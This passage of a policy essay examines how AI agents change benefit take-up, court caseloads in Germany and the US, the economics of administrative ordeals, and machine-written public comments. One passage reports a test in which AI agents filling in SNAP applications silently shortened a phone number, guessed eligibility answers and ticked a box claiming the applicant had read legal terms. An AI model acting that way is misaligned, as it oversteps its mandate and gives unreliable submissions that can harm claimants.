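| Learning | Discover that a benefit exists, understand the rules, work out whether they qualify | Watch for new entitlements, summarise the rules, compare them with the person's circumstances |
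| Compliance | Write formal letters, use confusing websites, find documents, meet deadlines | Draft the letter, operate the website, attach the documents, reply on time |
| Psychological | Explain the case to each new official, wait without news, face refusals | Remember the whole case, check for updates, make the follow-up calls |

An ordinary chatbot can already explain rules and draft letters. Most of the other tasks require access to a browser, files, a calendar or a phone.

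Making it easier to learn about benefits can create claims even if the form is as long as ever. The rule from the first section, p × V > c, describes people who weigh up whether to claim, which someone who has never heard of a benefit can't do. An agent that mentions the benefit can therefore lead to a claim that a simpler form would not have. About 1% of requests to Google's Gemini already involve help dealing with government, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite.

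### Budgets that assume people won't claim

Governments often budget on the assumption that many people won't claim. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, explicitly bases its benefit budgets on past take-up.

Suppose 100,000 people qualify for a benefit of $1,000 a year and 60,000 of them claim it, so the ministry budgets $60 million. If AI agents help half of the other 40,000 to claim, the cost rises to $80 million, even though every new claimant was already entitled to the money. A ministry that cannot spend more than $60 million would have to cut the benefit to $750 or exclude a quarter of the claimants.

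The office that handles the claims has a similar problem. It now receives a third more claims, and if each one also takes 50% longer to read, the work doubles.

Schmitz and colleagues say that governments are likely to reduce benefits where budgets cannot rise enough to pay for them when everyone who is eligible claims. People who were already claiming without help could then receive less money because others have started claiming too.

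### What a search of twelve countries found

*Flooding* happens when submitting takes less effort because of AI, and the resulting surge in the number or complexity of submissions strains an institution. Schmitz and colleagues looked for it in 12 countries, including Brazil, Estonia, Germany, South Korea and the United States. In each country, they covered the same 13 areas of government, such as tax, benefits, courts and complaints to regulators.

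An AI model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might have a problem. After a person had removed the least promising, AI models researched the remaining 2,210 and reviewed the evidence. A case had to meet three criteria:

1. AI could plausibly make submitting cheaper, for instance by writing a complaint that people can send online.
2. Official statements or other good sources showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
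3. An official or a reputable third party had attributed the change to AI.

Schmitz personally checked every case that the models had marked to keep or remove. Fewer than one in 25 of the original candidates met all three criteria, leaving 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions.

Government officials named AI as a cause in 58 of the 84 cases (69%). In the other 26, only third parties named it, such as news outlets or professional journals. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases, followed by complaints to regulators with ten and benefits with nine. In 87% of cases, the surge came from language models that wrote legally sophisticated text with little human effort.

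Submissions became more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%). Both happened in 42 cases, and in eight only a rise in number was reported. In 34 cases, submissions became more complex with no reported rise in number, so a cap on submissions per person would not have helped.

As the first section noted, people still do most of the submitting by hand, but the search could easily have missed agents that use government portals on their own. An official can guess that AI wrote a 60-page letter full of case law, but a form that an agent filled in looks like any other. The only sign might be a rise in the number of submissions, which could have many other causes.

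Schmitz and colleagues warn that their data can't show whether AI caused these surges or how common flooding is. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of the rises began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They also kept only cases that somebody had blamed on AI, so they can't tell how many similar surges had nothing to do with AI.

They argue that so many officials, in different countries and services, are unlikely to all be wrong about the cause. This is convincing as evidence that AI has made submissions more complex, because officials read them. It is less convincing as an explanation for the number of submissions, because everyone has heard of AI, and an office with a backlog may find it easier to blame chatbots than its own staffing or mistakes.

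### Which services are most exposed?

The effects so far have mostly been moderate, such as overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets. Schmitz and colleagues found that in the more serious cases, each successful submission was worth a lot of money to the claimant or obliged the institution to do a lot of work, and the difficulty of submitting had held demand down more than any rule had. Online money claims in the UK and South Korea fit this description, as do objections to property valuations in the Netherlands.

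The Dutch government responded by stopping intermediary companies from collecting fees on certain types of request. This removes these companies' reason to file in bulk, but a homeowner can still ask a chatbot to write an objection.

Most people in the dataset seem to have acted in good faith, but in Brazil some people applied for temporary disability benefit with medical certificates made by AI. The government has introduced AI tools to detect these certificates. As with the airline's hotel receipts, calling the doctor would be a more durable check than judging how the certificate looks.

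Schmitz and colleagues also built a risk matrix of 13 factors, grouped in the table, that may predict how likely a service is to be flooded and how serious the result would be.

| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Likelihood* | | |
| AI tools | Capable and cheap or free | Expensive or restricted |
| Way of submitting | Free text, sent online | Complicated logins, appointments in person |
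| Effort it used to take | A lot, so many people didn't bother | Little |
| Value of success | High | Low |
| *Severity* | | |
| Capacity | Few spare staff, unstructured documents | Standardised data that software can process |
| Legal duties | Staff must examine or answer everything | Staff may decline or combine requests |
| Budget | Assumes low take-up | Can cover everyone entitled |
| Cost of each success | A large payment or a court hearing | Small |

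Where filing a tax return is voluntary, people who expect a small refund often don't bother, and agents could change that. But each person can file only one return a year, so the number of taxpayers limits any surge in returns.

Nobody has yet tested whether the matrix predicts flooding. Schmitz and colleagues based it largely on theory and earlier surges and did not place their own 84 cases in it.

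### The German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about pensions, health insurance, disability support and benefits. They rarely charge claimants and don't require a lawyer, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). The work of writing to a court was therefore one of the few limits on the number of cases.

Some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, according to Schmitz and colleagues, who cite a German legal news site. That figure cannot be typical of the courts as a whole. Official counts are available for Hesse (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026*, 2026), North Rhine-Westphalia (Justiz NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*, 2026), and Berlin and Brandenburg (Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg, 2026).

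| State | New cases, 2024 | New cases, 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | 17,067 | 20,330 | 19% |
| Berlin | 20,049 | 23,265 | 16% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia (excluding urgent applications) | 60,671 | 66,308 | 9% |
| Brandenburg | 9,888 | 10,758 | 9% |

Growth closer to 55% does appear in urgent applications, in which people who cannot wait for an ordinary case ask a judge to act quickly. Walsroder Zeitung cites a survey by a German judges' journal in which urgent applications rose by 47% in 2025 and ordinary cases by 10%. In Hesse, urgent applications made up 15% of new cases in 2025 and 23% in the first quarter of 2026. Their number rose from about 760 in an average quarter of 2025 to about 1,400, while other cases rose by 9%.

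Judges deal with urgent applications first, so everyone else may wait longer. The average urgent case in Hesse took 1.2 months in 2025, down from 1.5, while the average ordinary case took 20.7 months, up from 20.

Submissions have also become longer. Schmitz and colleagues mention extreme cases of more than 4,000 pages. Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) describes statements of claim of up to 300 pages in Saxony, and Walsroder Zeitung reports that many applications now run to 20 pages or more. Wilhelm Wolf, the president of Hesse's higher social court, writes that many of the longer submissions don't adequately address the facts or the law behind the claimant's request. The judges' association NRV (2026) points out that courts must still examine all of it carefully.

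### How much of the German rise is due to AI?

German courts don't count AI-written submissions, so nobody knows how many they receive. Judges in several cities told reporters they were seeing more of them. When members of parliament asked about courts other than the social courts, the federal government replied in a Bundestag document that it had no concrete evidence of a current increase.

The rise followed a long decline. The welfare association VdK (2026) says that new social court cases across Germany fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, and links the fall to lost trust in the justice system. Hesse's total for 2025 was still lower than in every year from 2016 to 2020, but hospitals and health insurers brought many billing disputes in 2018 and 2019, which raised the earlier totals. Excluding health-insurance cases, Hesse's courts received about 17,200 cases in 2025, more than in any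 year since 2017.

The increase in Hesse also varied by type of case. Cases about income support for jobseekers rose by 42% in 2025, but pension cases rose by only 9% and accident-insurance cases not at all. A chatbot can write a letter about an accident as easily as one about income support, so chatbots probably don't explain the whole increase. Poorer people may have had more to dispute. The Hesse report mentions a weak economy and higher living costs. It also expects welfare reforms to add cases, but the first reform took effect only in July 2026, after the number of cases had already been rising for a year.

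The timing doesn't settle the question either. Hesse received only 1% more cases in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but the increase was 19% in the next quarter and 46% by the first quarter of 2026. A rise that starts more than two years after ChatGPT's release could reflect gradual adoption and better models, or something else that changed in 2025.

Disputes with jobcentres, the offices that pay income support, have grown even faster this year. In *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, Sell (2026) quotes figures from three organisations that support or represent claimants. From January to July 2026, formal objections rose by 31% on the year before, lawsuits by 19% and urgent applications by 125%. One of the organisations, Sanktionsfrei, says that jobcentres are deciding more harshly and that it now regularly gives people money to keep them from becoming homeless. Harsher decisions would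 increase all three, and urgent applications could rise most if more people risked losing their homes. But chatbots may also be suggesting urgent applications to people who would previously have filed an ordinary lawsuit or done nothing.

There is therefore good evidence that AI has made submissions longer. AI has probably also increased the number of cases, especially urgent ones, but these figures don't show by how much.

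### People without lawyers in US federal courts

The American evidence is more detailed. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases in federal courts, excluding those filed by prisoners. About 11% of cases had a self-represented party from 2005 to 2022, rising to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. These cases averaged 23,210 a year before AI and reached 41,490 in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 for 2026 by May.

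Shah and Levy looked for signs that AI caused the rise in self-represented cases. If AI mainly makes writing easier, the rise should be greatest where writing the complaint is most of the work. They divided 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before AI. The share of self-represented cases rose sharply in the types where self-representation was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely moved in the others, such as patents. The 2025 count also exceeded the highest count from any year before AI in all but six states.

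They also ran an AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and too few from people without lawyers, so we can't use it to estimate how many self-represented people use AI.

Courts also have more to do in each case. By spring 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in their first six months, up from 16.9 before AI. Combined with the larger number of cases, this raised the total per court by 158%. Entries also rose by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

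### Debt, politics and other explanations

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to the same chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still rely too heavily on AI as the explanation and offers several others.

Household debt is one possible explanation for the rise in people representing themselves, since people who fall behind on payments get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But debt would mainly increase the number of self-represented defendants, which fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896 in 2025. The number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167. Money problems could still explain why some people sue without a lawyer.

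Another possible explanation is that federal agencies stopped bringing cases on behalf of the public under the Trump administration, so people had to sue for themselves. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. This may account for some of the 2025 increase, but the self-represented share had already risen by about three percentage points in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before the administration took office.

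Georgetown Law also says that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. That is true of filings with and without lawyers, but the self-represented share had not yet begun to rise. It was 11.6% in 2022 and 11.4% in 2023.

Past economic downturns have also brought more people to court without lawyers. Georgetown Law says their filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, while MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* gives a rise of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. The 2025 total was 79% above the earlier average, a much larger increase than either.

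Georgetown Law's last objection is that AI detectors are unreliable and often flag the writing of non-native English speakers. The 2019–2022 complaints are a good check on this because they are also legal documents, though the sample has relatively few from people without lawyers. The detector flagged only one of them, and it would have flagged many more if it often mistook ordinary legal writing for AI.

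A second study, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026), covers about 2.8 million filings and finds that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% to 16.94%. The increase remained after adjustments for earlier trends and other factors. The two studies count many of the same cases, so they aren't independent evidence, but both make it harder to attribute the whole rise to an existing trend. AI is very likely one cause of the American increase and may well be the main one.

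### A flood, or unmet demand?

Even if AI caused every extra case, we would still need to know whether those cases deserved a hearing. In Rath's interview *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), the president of Germany's Federal Social Court warns that urgent applications written with AI could block the justice system. The opposite view is that people always had these disputes and can finally afford to pursue them. Georgetown Law accuses Shah and Levy of blaming people for using the one resource they can afford.

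The American outcomes support both views. The number of self-represented cases that settled within six months rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. The number that a judge dismissed rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, which is about two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. More people are probably getting something from the courts, but judges are also spending time on many more cases that fail.

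The mix of outcomes has hardly changed. Settlements went from 20% to 23% of these cases and dismissals from 60% to 63%. This is surprising because easier filing should attract weaker cases. AI may have improved the arguments enough to make up for it, or the difficulty of legal writing may have kept out people who write badly rather than people with bad cases. Both explanations are tentative because the figures leave out cases that last longer than six months.

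In Germany, people filed about half a million objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025. Between a quarter and a third of completed objections led to at least a partial correction, and 51% of the successful ones succeeded because of an error or omission by the administration. If as many objections were completed as filed, jobcentres corrected at least 125,000 decisions that year. Many of the objections were justified, and better first decisions would have spared both sides the work.

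German court figures can look much worse, depending on what they measure. In Hesse in 2025, claimants fully or partly won 16% of the ordinary cases that judges decided. But judges decided only 22% of ordinary cases, and the rest ended in other ways, including settlements and concessions by the authorities. About a third of lawsuits involving jobcentres led to at least a partial correction.

Weaker cases may be reaching the courts. In Saxony, claimants' success rate in cases that judges decided fell from 23.35% in 2024 to 21.22% in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen. But it had been falling since 2022, when it was 26.34%, so AI may not be the reason.

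The two views conflict much more over the number of cases than over the length of submissions. Someone who goes to court to get a benefit they were wrongly refused is using the system as intended, even if ten thousand others do the same. But a 300-page statement of claim takes up the judge's time and may hide the one fact that would have won the case. Shorter submissions would help the courts without turning anybody away.

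### What governments have done so far

Governments had responded explicitly to flooding in 56% of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, usually with small measures such as guidance on AI use. In 21 cases, they introduced their own AI tools, nearly always for a single step of the process. In 14, they made submitting harder, and in 13 they changed the service slightly. South Korea, for instance, set up a way to check whether the case numbers people cite are genuine.

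Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to prevent most services from breaking down. They worry more that governments will choose the quickest response and make access harder again. A government can impose a fee or close an online channel soon after a surge begins, but a proper redesign can take years. They recommend that governments work out now which services are exposed, connect the most exposed ones to digital identity systems, and check which countermeasures the law allows.

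Germany may soon introduce measures against AI-written urgent applications. The state justice ministers called for them in November 2026, and taz reports that they could include a fee. Bumann's *Die spezifischen Rahmenbedingungen des Sozialrechts und ihre Auswirkungen für Intensivkläger* describes a similar proposal that Hesse made in 2020, before ChatGPT was released, to charge people who file many cases €30 for each level of court.

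The judges' association NRV instead suggests online filing with assistance, for both urgent and ordinary cases. A claimant who has help stating the problem clearly might need only a page or two, and the judge would have less to read.

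## Did paperwork keep out the right people?

AI agents can get people past a tiresome form, and whether that matters depends on whom the form kept out. It may have deterred people who barely needed the benefit, or people who needed it badly but couldn't cope with the paperwork. Economists were debating which group paperwork deters long before language models existed, and some have tested it in the field.

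### Why a tiresome form might help the poor

A government can't see how much each person needs help. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued that an ordeal, such as tedious paperwork, can reveal it. In their example, one eligible person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. If the effort of applying takes away 11 units, the second person won't apply, but the first will still gain 89. The 11 units are wasted, but the government can use the money it saves on people who don't apply to make larger payments to those who do.

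This works only if the ordeal is a smaller burden for the needy, relative to what they gain, than for everyone else. Suppose a town has $20,000 to give away and can't tell its 100 poor residents, who earn $10 an hour, from its 100 comfortable ones, who earn $60. An equal split would give each resident $100. If applying takes four hours, a comfortable resident gives up time worth $240 and a poor one gives up time worth $40. Only the poor apply, so each gets $200 and is $160 better off.

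Suppose the town offers the same $200 grant but uses a complicated form. A comfortable resident needs two hours to fill it in, which are worth $120 to them, and has a 90% chance of getting it right. The expected payment is $180, so they apply. A poor resident who reads slowly needs four hours, worth $40 to them, and has a 15% chance of getting it right. The expected payment is only $30, so they don't apply.

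Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, show that in Nichols and Zeckhauser's own model, an ordeal that takes time deters high earners, but one that takes mental effort can deter the people the program is for.

Even an ordeal that sorts people well on average can be cruel to some of them. Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a little girl with viral encephalitis whose public health insurance would pay for her care only if she stayed in hospital, though she preferred to be at home. President Reagan had the rule waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the rule might still make sense in general, since people with great medical need usually prefer to be in hospital.

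### Making people apply in Indonesia

In 2011, Indonesia was expanding a program that paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. For *Self-Targeting* (2016), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to randomly assign 400 villages to one of two enrollment methods. In half the villages, officials listed households that might qualify, visited them and enrolled those that passed a test of about 30 questions on things like the roof and whether the family owned a motorbike. In the other half, people had to travel up to a few kilometres and queue to take the same test.

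Poorer households were much more likely to apply. At the 5th percentile of consumption, 61% applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. Where people had to apply, those who received the benefit consumed 21% less per person than beneficiaries in the other villages. That estimate rests on only 159 households, and adjusting for differences between areas reduces it to 11%, which could be chance. A larger sample of 904 households gives 18–19% with or without the adjustment.

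The application requirement helped even the very poorest, though most of them still got nothing. Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% received the benefit in villages where people had to apply, compared with 7% where officials chose whom to visit, probably because the officials' lists left out many of the poorest.

Alatas and colleagues estimate that better-off households stayed away mostly because they expected to fail the test, rather than because their time was more valuable, so even a little effort deterred them. In the rule p × V > c, their *p* was already low. Moving the registration site further away reduced applications from rich and poor alike and did not improve targeting.

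### When Social Security offices closed

Local offices of the US Social Security Administration help people apply for disability benefits, but other officials decide who is disabled enough to qualify. Deshpande and Li studied 118 office closures by comparing areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs a few years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%.

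Deshpande and Li treat targeting as better if a larger share of applicants qualifies after the change, which is true when

(1 + change in recipients) / (1 + change in applicants) > 1

Here the ratio is 0.84/0.90, or about 0.93, so the closures made targeting worse. Each postal area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per quarter. If losing the office's help didn't lower the success rate of people who still applied, about four-fifths of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with just over half of applications in general.

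The closures reduced applications by only 3% among people with the most severe conditions and 5% among people who would have been refused. Applications fell most, by 34%, among people whose claims succeed only on appeal, which are probably the hardest claims to document. They also fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 5% among college graduates.

On average, the closures added only ten minutes of driving and five minutes of waiting at the office. If applicants had considered only time, they would have had to value it at about $100 an hour, but they had earned only about $15,000 a year before applying. Many had probably lost something they needed more than time, such as someone to explain the form.

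### Help with food-assistance forms

In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) tested the effect of removing a barrier to SNAP, the main US food-assistance program. They identified about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP but didn't receive it. They sent nothing to one group, sent a second a letter saying they were likely to qualify, and sent a third the same letter with the number of a charity that would help them fill in the application and collect the documents.

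| | No contact | Letter | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled within nine months | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Average monthly benefit of those enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |

SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes, so the falling averages mean the letter and the help brought in less needy people. If the 6% would have enrolled anyway, the additional enrollees in each group received just under $80 a month on average. They were also healthier than the people who enrolled unprompted.

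By this measure, removing the barrier made targeting worse, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict, but more of the neediest people got help. The share of enrollees who received $194 a month, the maximum for someone living alone, fell from 21% to 15%, but enrolment tripled, so the number receiving that amount roughly doubled, from about 12 to 26 per 1,000 people contacted.

About 70% of the people who got a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo suggest that outreach that reached people who don't open their mail might have had the opposite effect on targeting.

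### Why the results differ

Most villagers in Indonesia were too well off to qualify, so an application requirement could deter many ineligible people. In Pennsylvania, the researchers had selected people who probably qualified, so the barrier could only separate eligible people from those with a slightly stronger claim.

The type of effort also differed. Indonesian applicants had to turn up and answer questions, while American disability claimants had to describe their treatment, work history and daily activities in detailed forms, which is harder for people with little education. The Indonesian study therefore supports asking people to turn up, but provides little evidence about the effects of a 30-page form.

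The three studies also measured need differently. Alatas and colleagues used household consumption, Deshpande and Li mainly used the government's own decisions, and Finkelstein and Notowidigdo used benefit amounts and health. The Indonesian study made its comparison against officials' imperfect lists, so its result might have been smaller if the government had visited every household.

### What an agent does to an ordeal

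In the town with $20,000 to give away, suppose an agent can complete the four-hour application for almost nothing.

| Who has an agent | Grant per person | Poor resident's gain after time spent | Comfortable resident's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $200 | $160 | $0 |
| Everybody | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Only comfortable residents | $100 | $60 | $100 |

If everybody has an agent, the ordeal no longer separates the poor from the comfortable, and the result is the same as if the town had never asked for applications. If only comfortable residents have one, the poor do worse than they would have with no ordeal at all. If the town then triples the paperwork in response to the extra applications, applying by hand takes $120 worth of time for a $100 grant, so the poor stop applying.

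The result is better with the complicated form, where an agent that raises a poor resident's chance of filling it in correctly from 15% to 90% makes a $200 grant worth applying for. Disability claimants who have lost their local office might benefit in the same way, provided the agent is accurate and they can use it.

Agents could also undo the Indonesian result if people could take the asset test online. Households with roughly twice the target level of consumption still had up to a 5–10% chance of passing. If 100 of 1,000 such households apply and 5% pass, five get benefits by mistake. If agents apply for all 1,000, the same test lets 50 through.

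Some ordeals would still work against AI agents, which can't stand in a queue or spend a night in hospital. But these requirements are hardest on people who are ill, disabled or looking after children.

### Who has an agent?

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Most of those who didn't were 50 or older, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). The Pennsylvania letters had trouble reaching the same age group.

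Fewer people use AI in dealings with government. In a July 2026 survey by PayIt, a company that sells online government services, 12.4% of people who used such services said AI search had helped them find one, according to MeriTalk SLG. Among Gen Z respondents, the share was 22.3%.

The most detailed evidence is British. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* draws on a survey of 3,287 people that the law-reform charity and university researchers conducted in the winter of 2025–26. Of the 1,428 who had recently had a legal dispute, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among 18- to 24-year-olds and 10% among 55- to 64-year-olds, though both groups were about equally likely to have legal problems. Chatbot users were also more likely to be male and employed.

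Chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, so chatbots mostly added to the help of people who already had some. Many of the disputes were with shops, landlords or employers rather than the state. The survey was online, so it left out people without internet access, and the real gap is probably wider.

These figures are for chatbots, and an agent that can complete the form is harder to find. Propel, whose app helps people manage food assistance, informally tested ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork on applications in two states for *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* Both found the right website and started the application, but neither finished within an hour without help. When given a phone number with too many digits, both just shortened it. They also guessed answers that could affect eligibility and ticked a box confirming that the applicant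 had read the legal terms.

Stronger models have come out since, so the hour-long struggle may already be out of date. But the mistakes point to a lasting inequality, because someone who needs the agent to explain the form may miss a wrong answer that someone who understands the form could catch. Propel also used top-tier accounts, which few people applying for food assistance can afford.

In *Agentic Inequality* (2025), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues distinguish between having access to an agent, how good it is, and how many a person can run. Falling prices help most with access. Sharp and colleagues expect basic agents to become widely available while inequality persists in the most valuable uses. Better agents already tend to beat weaker ones in negotiations, according to early evidence cited in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026). People claiming a benefit also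 compete when the budget is fixed or there is a queue, even though they aren't negotiating. If the benefit pays everyone who qualifies, one claimant's better agent doesn't directly reduce what others get.

A free public agent could narrow the gap. The UK took a small step towards one in May 2026, when it launched GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government services. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested it and found that it helped point people to the right page but that its accuracy might be limited, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

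### Screening, accident and saving money

Governments rarely design paperwork as an ordeal, but some barriers are meant to screen people. Zeckhauser's *Strategic Sorting* treats waiting times in health care as one such barrier, an alternative to prices or quotas. If AI agents get around a barrier like this, the government loses a way of telling who needs the service most and has to find another.

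Other barriers are accidental. When the Social Security Administration closed an office, it saved mostly rent, and losing eligible applicants served none of its goals. An AI agent that replaced the help those people lost would be correcting a mistake.

Some barriers survive because they save money, though officials seldom say so. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of people receiving SNAP in Arizona fell by 55% between April 2025 and April 2026. New federal requirements took effect in that period, and the total doesn't separate people who no longer qualify from people who do but failed to prove it. From October 2027, unless Congress delays the rule, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if more than 6% of their payments are wrong. Advocates for recipients fear that states will turn some people away rather than risk an error. If AI agents help those people claim successfully,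 the state has to find the money or cut the benefit openly.

### What each side would count as a loss

Defenders of ordeals would count the Pennsylvania trial's result as a loss, because help with the forms brought in people with smaller needs and each application cost the state about $134 to process. Under a fixed budget, the neediest would also have received less. Critics would object that the barrier had kept people from money the law already promised them and had taken up everybody else's time with forms. Some also think it is humiliating to make people prove their need by putting up with pointless work.

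The two sides can agree on every number and still disagree about who deserves help, so better data wouldn't settle this. Deshpande and Li estimate that if everyone who meets the government's current standard deserves support, the office closures cost society $5.40 for every dollar of benefit. If only people with the most severe disabilities do, the closures left society better off.

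## Can public comment processes cope with machine-written submissions?

US federal agencies write many of the detailed rules that put laws into effect, such as limits on power plant pollution. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must publish a proposal and let the public comment on it before finalizing most of these rules. This procedure is called *notice-and-comment*. Anyone can comment, including companies and people living abroad, and many comments now arrive through a government website, Regulations.gov.

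An agency must consider the comments on a proposed rule and explain its final rule. Someone harmed by the rule can sue, and a court may strike it down if the agency ignored an important problem that a comment had raised. But *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) explains that judges generally hold agencies to account only for failing to answer technical arguments or arguments about competing interests. An agency therefore takes little legal risk if it ignores a resident's story about living next to a power plant.

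Agencies consider the substance of comments rather than counting them as votes. An agency needs to answer even a single letter that finds an error in its cost estimate, but it may need only one response to a million letters that call the rule a disgrace. In theory, this makes the process hard to flood, because repeating an argument doesn't strengthen it.

### Volume, false names and new arguments

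Machine-written comments can cause three separate problems. A large number of comments takes up staff time and misleads anyone who treats the total as an opinion poll. False names make a few people look like thousands and attribute opinions to people who never expressed them. Staff may also need to reply to each distinct argument, even if one honest person sent them all.

A campaign can cause any of these problems without the others. If 20,000 people knowingly send the same letter, the agency has only volume to deal with. If a trade association sends a 600-page comment under its own name, it deceives nobody, but someone at the agency still has to work through it.

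The best-known case of comments filed under false names did not depend on AI. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and in 2021 the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. Marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but several made up people's consent. On the other side, a 19-year-old student sent 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules, using software that invented names and addresses.

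The broadband campaign paid about 50 cents for each fake comment. The comments may have had little effect, since the FCC said it had not relied on comments without substance when it repealed the rules.

Two years later, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested whether a machine could also write the substance of the comments. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to change its Medicaid program, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. Weiss had GPT-2, an early language model, write 1,001 comments on the request and submitted them automatically. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. In a follow-up survey, people did no better than guessing at telling the machine's comments from human ones. Weiss then told the agency what had happened and withdrew the comments.

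### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 to reject rules that would have charged manufacturers a fee for each gas furnace or water heater they sold and set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The board sent them back to a committee.

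The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, though most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Public records later showed that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

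District staff had noticed that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and that several others came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that two said they had sent the email and three knew nothing about it.

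Three denials are enough to show that something went wrong, but not how often. Even if the five people who answered had been a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing about their email could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, since people surprised to learn of an email in their name may be more likely to answer. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

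CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If every email was genuine, about 4% of those people responded, so the total alone doesn't show fraud. Clevinger has since denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that CiviClick offers it to clients for personalising messages. Nobody has published proof that AI wrote the emails. Residents who never agreed to send an email are affected in much the same way whether AI or a template produced it.

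Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, claimed in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". After the investigation, he described the emails as one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. He didn't say who paid for the campaign. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

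Insiders at the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The result would have flipped if two members had voted the other way, so a small influence could have been enough. But the members had other reasons to hesitate. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023, and in the weeks before the vote a US attorney threatened to sue the district if it banned or penalised gas appliances. About 250 people also joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. We can't tell whether the campaign changed the outcome, because we don't know which members read the emails or how they would have voted without them.

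In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Then 22 state and local officials repeated the request and extended it to three more district attorneys, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). As of mid-March, no formal investigation had begun, and the district was considering a secure portal for comments. Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lets residents search a database of the comments for their own names.

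A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were about to phase out gas water heaters. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI, acting for a business group, sent at least 85 of the letters opposing the rule. Staff recommended a one-year delay. One person could write 85 letters in a week or two, so the concern is whose opinions they expressed rather than how many arrived.

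### Energy in Japan and housing in Britain

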